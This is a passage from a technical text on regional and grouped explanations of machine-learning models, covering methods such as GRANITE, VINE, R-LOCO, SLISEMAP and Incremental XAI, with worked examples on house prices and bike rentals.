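GADGET can also use other kinds of effect, such as accumulated local effects (ALE). Individual conditional expectation curves may include unrealistic combinations of feature values, as in the earlier example of children six feet tall. ALE reduces this problem by changing a feature only within a narrow interval around each case's actual value. When Herbinger and colleagues made X₁ and X₃ strongly correlated, the version of GADGET that uses ALE still split on X₃ at about the right threshold, and its curves didn't extend to combinations absent from the data.

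A third version uses SHAP values, which split the effect of an interaction among the features involved. In the uncorrelated test, the SHAP curves for X₁ had half the slope of the other regional curves, about 1.5 instead of 3. The regions were the same, but a reader who took the SHAP slope as the change in output per unit of X₁ would underestimate that change by half.

With many features, some apparent disagreement may come from noise that the model has learned. Herbinger and colleagues therefore propose a test called PINT to run before GADGET. It repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among the training cases, retrains the model and measures the disagreement. GADGET then uses only the features with more disagreement in the real model than in most of the models trained on shuffled outcomes. The test requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model, so someone who can only query a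 finished model can't use it.

### Regions where explanation methods agree

By 2026, Herbinger and colleagues had generalized this work with GRANITE, which looks for regions where different explanation methods give the same answer. It scores a region by the average difference between two explanations of the same cases, summed over the features, and uses a tree to find the partition with the lowest total. REPID and GADGET are special cases of GRANITE because making the individual cases' curves agree with each other is the same as making each curve, which includes interactions in full, agree with the average curve, which leaves them out.

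Explanations can also disagree because features are correlated. In the toy model described earlier, f(X) = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, suppose that X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1 than when it is −1. A method that changes X₄ alone gives an effect of 2 per unit. A method that compares cases with different observed values of X₄ gives a larger effect, because those cases also tend to differ in X₃. When GRANITE splits on X₃, X₃ is constant within each region, so both methods give 2.

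Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to models that predict hourly bike rentals. With a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, the main split separated working days from non-working days. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The table shows how much of the original disagreement between individual and average curves remained on held-out cases.

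| Levels of splits | Maximum number of regions | Disagreement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 3 | 8 | 4% |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar figures. By default, GRANITE tries at most 40 thresholds per feature, requires at least 20 cases in each region and undoes splits whose benefit doesn't justify an extra region. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so Herbinger and colleagues ran it on samples of 1,000.

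GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. When they change gradually, no finite number of regions removes the variation completely. For example, suppose the slope for one feature equals the value of another, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Dividing that range into k equal regions leaves 1/k² of the variance in the slopes, so two regions leave 25% and four leave about 6%. If the slope is the sum of two such features, it takes four regions to get down to 25% and 16 to get down to about 6%.

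One remedy is to allow a more complex explanation in each region, which reduces the number of regions but makes each one harder to read. GRANITE can leave in interactions between two features, which a reader can see on a two-dimensional chart, and split only to remove interactions among three or more. On the bike data, it then needed only one split, between working and non-working days, with a chart of hour and temperature for each side.

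### Models with region-dependent effects

Another option is to use a regional model to make the predictions. The explanation is then the model itself, so there is no faithfulness error, but the predictions may be less accurate than those of a more complex model. Bo and colleagues trained their linear explanations directly on King County sale prices. In cross-validation, the average error was $145,000 for one linear equation and $132,500 for the random forest. Using two regions gave an error of $138,000, which closed more than half of the gap.

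*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) develops this idea with curves instead of straight lines. It builds on the generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up one curve per feature. The paper's Conditionally Additive Local Models (CALMs) can have several curves for a feature, each for a different region. On the bike data, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

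The training procedure borrows GADGET's measure of disagreement and REPID's separate tree for each feature:

1. Train an accurate but complex reference model.
2. For the half of the features with the most disagreement, grow a tree that splits on the other features, by default to a depth of two.
3. Keep only the trees that noticeably improve the match with the reference model. An interaction between hour and working day shows up in the curves of both features, so one of the two trees is usually redundant.
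4. Fit one curve per region to the actual data.

On 24 data sets, CALMs were never less accurate than GAMs by more than the variation between test runs, and they were more accurate on 11. They added about eight curves on average and closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between GAMs and a gradient-boosted model in regression, and 31% in classification. A leading model that uses two-dimensional surfaces for pairs of features was more accurate than CALMs on 11 data sets and less accurate on one. However, the curves are easier to use. In a study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's curves and 34% using the surfaces, although they all saw the two in the same order.

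CALMs also show where changing one feature switches the curves for others, a problem that affects any regional explanation. In the bike model, temperature has one curve up to 6 a.m. and another from 7 a.m. Moving a case from 6 to 7 a.m. changes the hour's own contribution and also switches the curves for temperature and year. These switches add between 36 and 334 rentals, which the hour's curve doesn't include. CALM plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction of the jump. Similarly, extending a house past 2,500 square feet changes the factors for bathrooms, grade and age as well as the one for area.

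### Choosing the objective and the regions

The objective should match the explanation that people will read. If they will multiply feature values by factors, a linear model tree directly minimises the error they will face, whereas a regional effect method could miss a split that they need. In the ten-case example, the output bends at input 8, so a single line fits badly. REPID would still find no disagreement between cases, because the example has only one feature and every case therefore has the same curve.

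Ignoring bends that all cases share is an advantage when looking for groups that the model treats differently. A linear model tree might use its only split on such a bend and miss a minority with reversed effects. MUSE suits decisions between classes, but its objective ignores changes in the model's output that don't change the predicted class. For example, if the cut-off is 50%, it ignores a rise in a patient's estimated risk from 10% to 40%.

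More regions reduce the error but give people more to learn. With the four features of the King County houses, one, two and three levels of splits produce up to 8, 16 and 32 factors. The gains usually shrink with each level, as they did for GRANITE on the bike data. In regression, CALMs closed a median of 17% of the accuracy gap with one level, 37% with two and 49% with three, while the number of interactions a reader had to follow roughly doubled each time. These figures are a reason to start with one split and add another only if an important group still has a large error.

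A minimum region size protects against explanations that fit by coincidence. An equation with four factors and a constant can usually fit any five houses exactly, so a region of five would appear to have no error even if its factors were meaningless. But a high minimum can hide the atypical cases the split is meant to reveal. In the ten-case example, requiring four cases per region would force the split to come after case 6 at the latest, and the factor for the last cases would be 3.8 instead of 5. A minimum of 1% of the King County training data would be about 170 houses, and no smaller group could have its own region. The minimum should be smaller than the smallest group of interest, provided that group has several times as many cases as its explanation has factors.

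Rules with one condition are the easiest to apply, since anyone can check whether a house has 2,500 square feet. Combinations of conditions are needed when the model's behaviour depends on them, as in the example with A and B, but each added condition leaves fewer cases in the region and gives the reader more to remember. Weighted sums, such as "16 × bathrooms + 120 × grade < 697" from Bo and colleagues, are even harder to apply. To place the 66-year-old house, a reader would have to calculate 16 × 1.75 + 120 × 6 = 748 and compare it with 697.

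Features can share one set of regions, or each can have its own. Separate regions avoid unnecessary splits. In the bike model, for example, humidity keeps a single curve while the hour has two. But the same day can then be typical for one feature and atypical for another. Shared regions make it possible to call a whole case typical or atypical, and to give people one set of factors for each group.

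Bo and colleagues note that analysts can set the threshold themselves instead of searching for it, for example to match a distinction that users already make. A threshold set this way can give much of the benefit of splitting even when it is in the wrong place. In the ten-case example, a split after case 5 removes more than two-thirds of the squared error. But the factor for the right-hand region is then 3, while the model's output rises by 1 per step up to case 8 and by 5 per step after it, so the factor is wrong for every case in that region.

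## Grouping cases by how the model treats them

A search over thresholds can only find groups that thresholds separate. The alternative is to calculate an explanation of the model's behaviour for every case, group cases with similar explanations, and then look for a description of each group. The groups can have any shape, because the feature values are not used directly until the last step. But if that step fails, nobody can tell from a new case's feature values which group it belongs to.

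### Clustering effect curves

Britton's method, VINE, groups cases by their individual conditional expectation curves. It handles each feature separately, in four steps:

1. Calculate the curve for every case.
2. Cluster the curves by their slopes.
3. For each cluster, find the threshold on a single feature that best separates its members from all other cases.
4. Merge clusters with nearly identical rules, meaning the same feature, the same direction and thresholds within 5% of the feature's range.

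Clustering by slope puts parallel curves together even if one is much higher than the other. When Britton compared the heights of the curves instead, the groups looked wrong.

The chart for each feature shows the average curve for all cases in black and a coloured curve for each cluster, labelled with its rule. In the bike-sharing data, the black curve for perceived temperature peaks at 70 to 75 degrees. The coloured curves show three exceptions: rentals in the late afternoon and evening peak higher, rentals in the morning and early afternoon stay mostly flat until it gets very hot, and rentals on warm winter days have an especially high peak at a lower temperature. A company that saw only the black curve might shrink its fleet in winter and miss the demand on those warm days.

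The curves can include impossible cases, so some clusters describe only such cases. For example, an early version of VINE found that the model predicted unusually few rentals for spring days between July and December.

Britton tested VINE on gradient-boosted models of three data sets. One test checked the rules against the H-statistic, which measures how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects. The feature in a cluster's rule was among the three strongest interactors 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 23% to 30% expected by chance. Another test simulated a reader who predicts the model's output from the charts. The simulated reader started from the average prediction and, for each feature, added the change shown by the curve whose rule matched the case. If several rules matched, it averaged their curves, and if none did, it used the black curve.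 On all three data sets, these estimates were closer to the model's output than estimates from the black curves alone. On two data sets, they were also closer than estimates from each case's own curve, possibly because averaging removes some instability. Britton used the same cases to fit the models and test the charts, and treats the scores as a ceiling on what a person could achieve by reading the charts this way.

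A rule rarely matches its cluster exactly. Suppose a cluster has 100 members and its rule captures 80 of them plus 40 other cases. A reader using the rule would then apply the coloured curve to 120 cases, a third of them from outside the cluster. It is therefore important to measure faithfulness error on all the cases that satisfy the rule, not only on the cluster's members.

### Clustering by feature importance

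Amoukou and Brunel group cases by which features matter to their outputs. Their method, R-LOCO, uses leave-one-covariate-out importance, where "covariate" is another word for feature. The score measures how much worse a prediction becomes without the feature:

Δⱼ = (y − f₋ⱼ(x))² − (y − f₀(x))²

Here y is the output for the case, f₀ is a model trained on all the features, and f₋ⱼ is a model trained without feature j. For regression, the full definition also divides the score by the variance of the outputs. R-LOCO then has five steps:

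1. Train f₀ and one further model for each feature left out.
2. Calculate the score of every feature for every case, which gives each case a list of scores.
3. Cluster the cases by these lists.
4. Average each feature's score within each cluster. These averages are the explanation for every case in the cluster.
5. Assign new cases to clusters by their distance from the members' feature values.

The method needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it also works when nobody can query the original model.

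The earlier model that switches features at X₆ = 0 shows how the grouping works. Suppose all its weights are 1, so the output is X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is negative and X₃ + X₄ when it is positive. The features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The table shows the scores for three cases, assuming the trained models are perfect.

| | Case P | Case Q | Case R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
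| X₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| X₃ | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| X₄ | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| X₆ | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Output | 1.4 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Importance of X₁ | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Importance of X₂ | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Importance of X₃ | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Importance of X₄ | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Importance of X₆ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For example, a model that isn't given X₁ has to use the average value of X₁, which is 0. It predicts 0.6 for case P instead of 1.4, so the squared error is 0.64.

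Cases P and Q have almost identical inputs, 0.1 apart, and similar outputs. But the output depends on X₁ and X₂ for P and on X₃ and X₄ for Q, so the two cases fall in different groups. Cases P and R are 3.15 apart and have opposite outputs, but they share a group because their importance scores are the same.

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on this model and two harder ones, all with independent features. The second model has squares and square roots. The third multiplies pairs of features and has two switches, which create four regions. For each case, they left out the switching features and measured what share of the features that truly affected the output were among those with the highest scores. The table shows the average over 50 runs.

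| Method | Linear | Curved | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Same scores, clusters based on inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global set of scores | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

Grouping by importance was clearly better than grouping by inputs on the first two models, but barely better on the third. Using the true regions on the third model would have raised the share from 67% to 94%, so most of the remaining errors came from the clustering. These models also suit the method, because each has sharp boundaries between regions.

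Misplaced cases change a group's average importance scores in proportion to their share of the group. If 10% of the cases in P's group belonged in Q's, the group's average importance for X₃ would be about 0.03 instead of 0, and its average for X₁ would fall from 0.33 to 0.30. An analyst who doesn't know the true regions can check how much the importance scores vary within each cluster. In one example from the linear model, the average variance was 0.002 for clusters based on importance and 0.012 for clusters based on inputs.

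Amoukou and Brunel described the clusters by training a decision tree to predict which cluster a case belongs to. For the clusters based on importance, the tree split first on X₆ at 0.00, the true boundary. For those based on inputs, it split first on X₅, which the model doesn't use.

They also explained gradient-boosted models of two real data sets, then tested the explanations by replacing the most important features with zeros and measuring how much the models' error changed. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO identified influential features better than every alternative. On the California housing data, it was best for the top three features, but an earlier method that looks for regions where explanations agree was slightly better for the rest. Replacing values with zeros can create unrealistic cases, so this is weaker evidence than the tests with known answers.

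R-LOCO's scores don't show the direction of an effect, so they can miss a group in which effects are reversed. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. If X₂ averages zero, both features have an importance of X₂² whatever the sign of X₁, so the clustering can't separate the two halves. They suggest adding the signed difference f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x) to each list of scores, but this doesn't fully solve the problem in their example. A case with X₁ negative and X₂ = 0.5 and a case with X₁ positive and X₂ = −0.5 both have an output of −0.5, and their extended lists are identical. VINE would separate them because their curves for X₂ have slopes of −1 and 1.

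An importance score also doesn't show how much the output changes when a feature changes, so a person can't use it to predict the output. Amoukou and Brunel point out that an analyst can fit a linear model within each cluster, which would give each cluster its own factors.

### Grouping cases that share a linear model

Another approach is to group cases that one simple model can fit. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues introduced SLISE in *Sparse Robust Regression for Explaining Classifiers*. It looks for the largest set of cases that a sparse linear model, one with few non-zero coefficients, can fit within a chosen error. *Robust regression via error tolerance* shows that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time, so SLISE finds an approximate solution.

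In the ten-case example, the line y = x fits the first eight cases exactly, and no line fits a larger set. Cases 9 and 10 are left over, so the method identifies them as atypical without a rule or a list of candidate groups. To explain a particular case, SLISE requires the line to pass through it. For case 10, the largest set is cases 8, 9 and 10, which lie on the line y = 5x − 32.

SLISE explains one case at a time. Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, extended it to a whole data set by placing every case on a two-dimensional map and fitting a local model for each. The algorithm adjusts the positions and the models together to minimise:

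total error = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (error of case i's model on case j)

The weight wᵢⱼ falls exponentially with the distance between cases i and j on the map. Each case's model therefore has to fit nearby cases well, and cases that need different models move apart. A setting for the size of the map controls how local the models are, from one model shared by all cases on a very small map to a separate model for each case on a very large one.

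Björklund and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns the largest of three features and ignores a fourth. The inputs are random, so an ordinary map of them shows no structure. SLISEMAP produces three clusters, one for each feature that can be the largest, and the local model in each cluster returns that feature. If two features tie for largest, the case fits two clusters equally well, just as case 8 in the ten-case example lies on both lines. In data on Boston house values, some cases also fitted several parts of the map, so a case's position isn't always unique.

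The same data show how looking at a group can correct an impression formed from the whole data set. In most clusters, the amount of industry in an area was a weak positive factor in the local models. In one cluster, where areas had more industry than in the data set as a whole, it was a strong negative factor.

Björklund and colleagues also measured the share of cases each local model fits, using an error limit at which a single global model fits 30% of cases. Across four data sets, the average share ranged from 35% to 57% for SLISE, 23% to 35% for SLISEMAP, 9% to 27% for LIME with its usual settings, and 8% to 24% for SHAP. LIME and SHAP may fit fewer real cases because they usually build their explanations from artificial variants of a case.

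### Reducing many local explanations to a few

Some methods start with hundreds of local explanations and reduce them to a few by selecting or merging. Submodular pick, which comes with LIME, selects explanations that cover the globally important features without being too similar to each other. GLocalX merges local rules into a global set, but it only works for classifiers.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, present a more general procedure. It works with any local explanation that can estimate the model's output for other cases:

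1. Generate local explanations for a random sample of cases, by default 500.
2. Calculate the error of every explanation on every case.
3. Select the explanation that improves the chosen objective most, then the one that adds most to it, and so on until the set reaches the chosen size.
4. Match each case to the selected explanation with the smallest error.

The selection can minimize average error, maximize coverage (the share of cases that at least one selected explanation fits within a chosen error limit), or balance the two. Selecting explanations one at a time may miss the best set, but it guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible coverage or reduction in error.

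Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the procedure on twelve data sets. On many of them, five explanations matched the model's outputs on new cases about as well as all 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five improved the match only a little. On artificial data with four groups, each following its own linear equation, the procedure recovered equations close to the originals and assigned most cases to the right equation.

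On a data set about adults' incomes, the method was at least as faithful as submodular pick. Both took seconds, while GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds. When the explanations were simple rules, the method's results were similar to GLocalX's. But on new cases from the same data, a single global linear model had a lower average error than even the full set of local explanations, although the local explanations did better on the cases used to create them. A small set of explanations therefore needs to be compared with one global explanation on held-out cases, as well as with the larger set it replaces.

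Similar ideas work for text, which has no fixed columns to split on. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for the smallest set of words that is enough for the model to make the same decision when the rest of the text is masked. Their algorithm masks words one at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the model's score least. It then restores words, starting with the last one masked, until the score is high enough again. In a beer review with a positive prediction for aroma, it found three separate sets of words that were each sufficient. Clustering such sets across many texts can show which patterns the model relies on, and the words describe each group. The method can only explain decisions that differ from the one the model would make about an average input.

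### Assigning a new case to a group

To predict the model's output, a person has to know which explanation to use before seeing the output. When the data is split on the inputs, the rule that creates a region also identifies its members. Grouping by explanations doesn't produce such a rule, so the methods that do this have different ways of deciding which group a case belongs to.

| Method | How a new case gets its group |
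|---|---|
| VINE | A threshold on one feature |
| R-LOCO | Distance to the members of each cluster |
| SLISEMAP | The local models that best fit the case's known output |
| ExplainReduce | The explanation matched to the nearest training case |

SLISEMAP's approach can explain a prediction the model has already made, but it can't be used in forward simulation because it needs the model's output. Claims about coverage have the same problem, because Seppäläinen and colleagues count a case as covered if any selected explanation fits it, and a person can check the fit only by knowing the output.

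Using distance avoids this problem but can bring back the errors that grouping by explanations was meant to prevent. If case P were new and case Q were its nearest neighbour, P would receive Q's explanation. The estimate would be only slightly wrong, at 1.6 instead of 1.4. But the explanation would imply that raising X₁ has no effect, when the model's output would actually rise by the same amount as X₁. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that matching to the nearest case has obvious limitations, and recommend choosing a distance measure that suits the data.

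Another problem with R-LOCO's formula is that it favours small clusters, because it adds up the distances to a cluster's members instead of averaging them. With 90 cases in one cluster and 10 in another, a new case would join the larger cluster only if its average distance to the smaller cluster's members were more than nine times its average distance to the larger cluster's members. Averaging the distances would remove this bias.

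Even with a better formula, people can't calculate distances to hundreds of cases in their heads. They need a short, accurate rule, such as a threshold on living area. In the earlier example, where the output is x for 90% of cases and −x for the rest, the single explanation 0.8x has a mean squared error of 0.36x². With a separate explanation for each group, every case that the rule puts in the wrong group has a squared error of 4x². The rule must therefore be wrong in fewer than 9% of cases for two explanations to have a lower error than one. A rule that is right 90% of the time, as calling every case typical would be, is not accurate enough.

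A group without a usable rule can still help an analyst find mistakes in a model, because the analyst already has the outputs. But the positions of cases on a map are hard to interpret. In *SUBPLEX*, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) showed five data scientists a tool that clusters local explanations and displays them on such a map. Most were sceptical of the layout, and some asked where the axes were or what the positions meant. The participants also struggled to remember and compare many features across groups.

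### Noise in the local explanations

If local explanations are unstable, an analyst who clusters them can put two cases that the model treats alike into different groups. LIME generates random variants of a case, so two runs on the same case can give different factors. The factors also depend on LIME's settings. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the width of LIME's neighbourhoods for a random forest trained on German credit data, 20% of the factors changed sign.

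Chan and colleagues measured how irrelevant values affect clustering. They created 10,000 cases in which one feature determined the class for the first half and another feature for the second half. They then explained a random forest with LIME and added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers to the explanations. Clustering accuracy fell sharply as they added columns, but it fell much less when they first used principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few that keep as much of the variation as possible. This protects against scattered noise, but it would not remove an error that affects many explanations in the same way.

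Noise can also form its own group. In a test with 6,600 credit applicants, Chan and colleagues found a cluster in which no feature had a large attribution. The expert using the tool treated these applicants as noise and removed them from the view, which made the other groups clearer. In a later test, the expert added meaningless features to the data and retrained the model. These features had relatively high attributions in the groups without a clear pattern, which suggested that the model's decisions about unusual applicants were easier to disturb. Removing such a group can therefore hide the atypical cases that most need an explanation.

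Clustering more stable explanations doesn't guarantee useful groups either. In the diabetes test, Amoukou and Brunel also clustered SHAP values and averaged them within each group, but the averages identified influential features no better than ordinary SHAP values did. ExplainReduce is less affected by noise in the factors because it selects explanations by their errors on real cases, so it is unlikely to keep one that fits only by chance. For methods that cluster the explanations themselves, an analyst can regenerate them with a different random seed and check how many pairs of cases stay in the same group.

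## Explaining atypical cases as changes to the typical explanation

Two separate explanations of the King County houses contain ten numbers: four factors and a constant for each region. Someone who has learned the first five gets no help with the other five, because any of them could be different. Bo and colleagues designed Incremental XAI to make the second explanation easier to learn. It has base factors for typical cases, and increments that a reader adds to the base factors for atypical cases:

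typical case: g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ
atypical case: g(x) = (b₀ + d₀) + (b₁ + d₁)x₁ + … + (bₙ + dₙ)xₙ

The base factors b₁ to bₙ have increments d₁ to dₙ, and the constant b₀ has the increment d₀. If an increment is zero, the reader has nothing new to learn about that term. If there are several minority regions, each has its own increments to the same base factors.

### Two worked houses

Bo and colleagues' tutorial for study participants includes the 66-year-old house and the larger, newer house from the earlier comparison. The table shows how both prices are calculated.

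| Feature | Base factor | Increment | Smaller house | Larger house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | $25,000 | 0 | 1.75 → $44,000 | 2.5 → $63,000 |
| Living area (thousand sq ft) | $95,000 | +$120,000 | 1.5 → $143,000 | 2.8 → $602,000 |
| Grade | $137,000 | 0 | 6 → $822,000 | 9 → $1,233,000 |
| Age (years) | $3,100 | +$760 | 66 → $205,000 | 16 → $62,000 |
| Constant | −$917,000 | −$371,000 | −$917,000 | −$1,288,000 |
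| Estimate on screen | | | $296,000 | $667,000 |
| Forest's prediction | | | $336,000 | $645,000 |

The contributions in the table add up to $297,000 and $672,000, slightly more than the estimates on screen, because the factors are rounded. Rounding matters most for grade. The screen shows a factor of $140,000, but a grade of 6 contributes $820,000, which implies a factor of about $137,000. A reader who multiplied by $140,000 would overshoot by another $18,000 for the smaller house and $27,000 for the larger one. For the larger house, that would more than double the explanation's error. Participants could see the exact factors by hovering over them.

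The increments make area and age worth more but lower the price of the larger house. Area adds $336,000 and age adds $12,000, but the constant subtracts $371,000, for a net change of −$23,000. A reader who remembered only the increment for area would expect the price to rise substantially.

### How the penalty removes increments

Bo and colleagues fit the base factors and increments together by minimising:

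loss = Σ over cases (g(x) − f(x))² + λ × Σ |increment|

The first term is the squared faithfulness error. The second penalizes the absolute size of the increments, with strength λ. For each candidate split, the algorithm gives the base factors to the majority region.

Penalizing absolute values can make an increment exactly zero. Suppose the best increment without a penalty is d*, and moving away from it adds c(d − d*)² to the squared error. With a penalty of λ|d|, the best increment moves closer to zero by λ/(2c), or becomes zero if d* was already within that distance of zero. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) calls this step soft-thresholding. If λ/(2c) is 20, an increment of 120 becomes 100 and an increment of 15 becomes 0.

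A penalty on squared increments would instead multiply both by the same fraction, for example turning 120 and 15 into 60 and 7.5, so both would remain on the screen. *Coordinate descent algorithms for lasso penalized regression* (2008) explains that this happens because a squared penalty is much smaller than an absolute one for small increments.

Bo and colleagues also tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of living area. The increments for bathrooms and grade were almost zero at every threshold, and the increment for area was zero at thresholds below 1,800 square feet.

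The penalty also changes the base factors. The table compares the incremental explanation with two separate regional explanations. The separate area factor for larger houses comes from *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), a later paper that extends the method.

| | Separate, smaller houses | Separate, larger houses | Incremental, smaller houses | Incremental, larger houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
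| Bathroom | $16,000 | $57,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Thousand sq ft | $63,000 | $240,000 | $95,000 | $215,000 |
| Constant | −$697,000 | −$1,660,000 | −$917,000 | −$1,288,000 |

With no increment for bathrooms, both regions share one factor of $25,000, which is between the two separate values. The base factors also differ from those of a global explanation. The global constant is −$1,040,000, because a global explanation has no increments to account for any of the difference between regions. The method gives two separate explanations when λ is zero, the global explanation when λ is very high, and results between the two for intermediate values.

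The method therefore loses some faithfulness in both regions in exchange for fewer numbers to learn. The ten numbers become eight, with five base values and three increments for area, age and the constant. An analyst could keep the typical explanation as accurate as possible by fitting the base factors to smaller houses alone and then holding them fixed. But the increments would then have to account for the whole difference between the regions, so fewer of them would be zero.

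The penalty also shrinks the increments that remain. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose which increments to keep, then refit without it.

A zero increment means only that a nonzero one would not have reduced the error enough to justify its penalty. It doesn't show that bathrooms have the same effect on the forest's predictions for small and large houses. In the separate explanations, the effects are $16,000 and $57,000, though these values aren't necessarily right either, because living area and bathrooms are correlated.

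### Units and the constant

The size of an increment depends on its units. An increment of $120,000 per thousand square feet is the same as $120 per square foot, but the penalty on it is a thousand times larger. Changing the units can therefore change which increments the penalty reduces to zero. Analysts usually avoid this by rescaling every feature to the same spread before fitting the model.

Penalties of this kind normally leave out the constant, as *Coordinate descent algorithms for lasso penalized regression* does, but the formula in Incremental XAI, read literally, also penalizes the constant's increment.

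In the ten-case example, the typical cases follow y = x and the last two follow y = 5x − 32, so the increments should be +4 for the factor and −32 for the constant. If the base stays at y = x and λ is 0.32, penalising both increments reduces the constant's increment to zero and the factor's to 0.64. When the constant can't move, the factor can't change much without pushing the line far away from the cases. Leaving the constant out of the penalty gives the factor an increment of 3.68, much closer to 4.

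### The drop at 2,500 square feet

As with separately fitted lines, the two explanations need not meet at the threshold. The displayed factors show how far apart they are, although Bo and colleagues did not report this calculation. At 2,500 square feet, the increments add up to:

2.5 × $120,000 − $371,000 + $760 × age = −$71,000 + $760 × age

The estimated price of a 16-year-old house therefore drops by about $59,000 when the house crosses the threshold. If the owner kept extending it, with everything else unchanged, the estimate would have to reach about 2,770 square feet to return to what it was just below the threshold. The increments together would raise the estimated price only above about 2,990 square feet.

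The drop is about $21,000 for a 66-year-old house, and for houses older than 93 years the change is an increase instead. These figures are approximate because the $120,000 is rounded, and the drop for the 16-year-old house could be anywhere between about $46,000 and $72,000.

The average faithfulness error can be low despite this drop, because the drop affects only houses near the threshold. But people often want to know what happens when one feature changes, and near the threshold the explanation implies that a slightly larger house is worth tens of thousands of dollars less. The forest itself may have a similar drop, so an analyst should check the forest before removing the drop from the explanation.

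One remedy is to require the two explanations to meet. The increments must then cancel out for every house of exactly 2,500 square feet, whatever its age, grade or number of bathrooms. This is possible only if the increments for those three features are zero and the constant's increment is −2.5 times the one for area. The whole change is then a single number:

change = d × (area − 2.5), for houses above 2,500 square feet

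A reader could remember this as "each thousand square feet above 2,500 is worth an extra $120,000", although refitting the explanation would change the amount. In the ten-case example, this form fits every case exactly with a single increment of 4 per step above 8. However, it can't describe a model that gives bathrooms a different weight in larger houses.

A milder fix is to measure area from the threshold. The predictions stay the same, but the constant's increment changes from −$371,000 to −$71,000, and readers can see most of the drop directly. A penalty on the constant would then also penalize the drop.

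The factors could also change gradually. *A Pliable Lasso* (Tibshirani and Friedman, 2017) lets each factor vary as a linear function of other variables, such as age or time. For houses, the value of a bathroom could rise steadily with living area. This would avoid a threshold, but readers would have to calculate the factor for each house before using it.

### Shared factors in statistics

Statisticians had already developed a very similar model for data that come in known groups. *Data Shared Lasso* (Gross and Tibshirani, 2016) gave all groups a shared set of factors and let each group differ from it in a few places. ("Lasso" means regression with an absolute-value penalty.) In one application, sending people a credit card promotion had very little effect on average, but targeting one subgroup increased the proportion of people who took the card by 15%.

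Craig, Pilanci and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining and the Lasso*, state the quantity it minimises, which in the notation used here is:

½ Σ over cases (y − prediction)² + λ × (Σ |shared factor| + Σ over groups, rₖ × Σ |increment in group k|)

A large rₖ keeps group k's factors close to the shared ones, and a small rₖ lets them differ. Apart from the penalty on the shared factors, the method differs from Incremental XAI in three main ways. The groups are fixed in advance, the method fits actual outcomes instead of a model's outputs, and every group has increments, including the largest.

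Ballout, Garcia and Viallon (2019), in *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases*, show that if the weight for one group becomes infinite, that group can't have increments. Its factors become the shared factors, and the increments of all other groups are measured from them. Incremental XAI uses this form, with the majority region as the reference group. Bo and colleagues do not cite the 2019 paper, so it may not have influenced them.

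The choice of reference group can affect the result. Suppose three groups have factors of 2, 2 and 5 for a feature. With the first group as the reference, only the third group needs an increment, but with the third group as the reference, both of the others do. The best reference can also differ between features. Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, prove that the choice of reference affects whether the method can identify which factors differ between groups.

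In Incremental XAI, the choice of typical region affects the fit only when there are three or more regions. With two, swapping the regions only reverses the signs of the increments, and the penalty doesn't depend on signs. Treating smaller King County houses as typical therefore affects what people learn first, but not the estimates for a given split.

The data shared lasso avoids choosing a reference group. When all the weights are 1, each shared factor is the median of the groups' factors and zero. In the example, the median of 0, 2, 2 and 5 is 2. Using medians can reduce the number of increments, but the shared factors may come from different groups and together describe none of them. A base that fully explains the majority region is more useful for teaching people, because they can use it before learning any increments.

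The statistical version also makes the explanation easy to fit once the split is known. Ballout and colleagues, like Ollier and Viallon, describe doing this by adding columns to the data. For the houses, the analyst would copy the four feature columns, add a column of ones for the constant, and set all five new columns to zero for smaller houses. If the analyst turns off the penalty for the original columns, ordinary lasso software can then estimate the base factors from those columns and the increments from the new ones.

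Another reason sharing factors can help small groups is that they often have too few cases to estimate their own factors. Craig and colleagues first fit one model to all groups, then fit a model for each group that starts from a chosen fraction of the overall model's predictions and favours the features that model used. They tested this on 714 patients with three types of cancer, using genetic data to predict how long each patient would remain free of disease. They scored the models with the C-index, which measures how often a model ranks pairs of patients correctly, with 0.5 being chance.

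For the 72 patients with pancreatic cancer, the two-step method scored 0.76, compared with 0.52 for a single overall model and 0.53 for a separate model. The test held out 20% of the data, which included only about 14 pancreatic patients, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The shortage of cases is less serious for a surrogate, because an analyst who can query the model can generate more outputs.

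### Defaults and exceptions as rules

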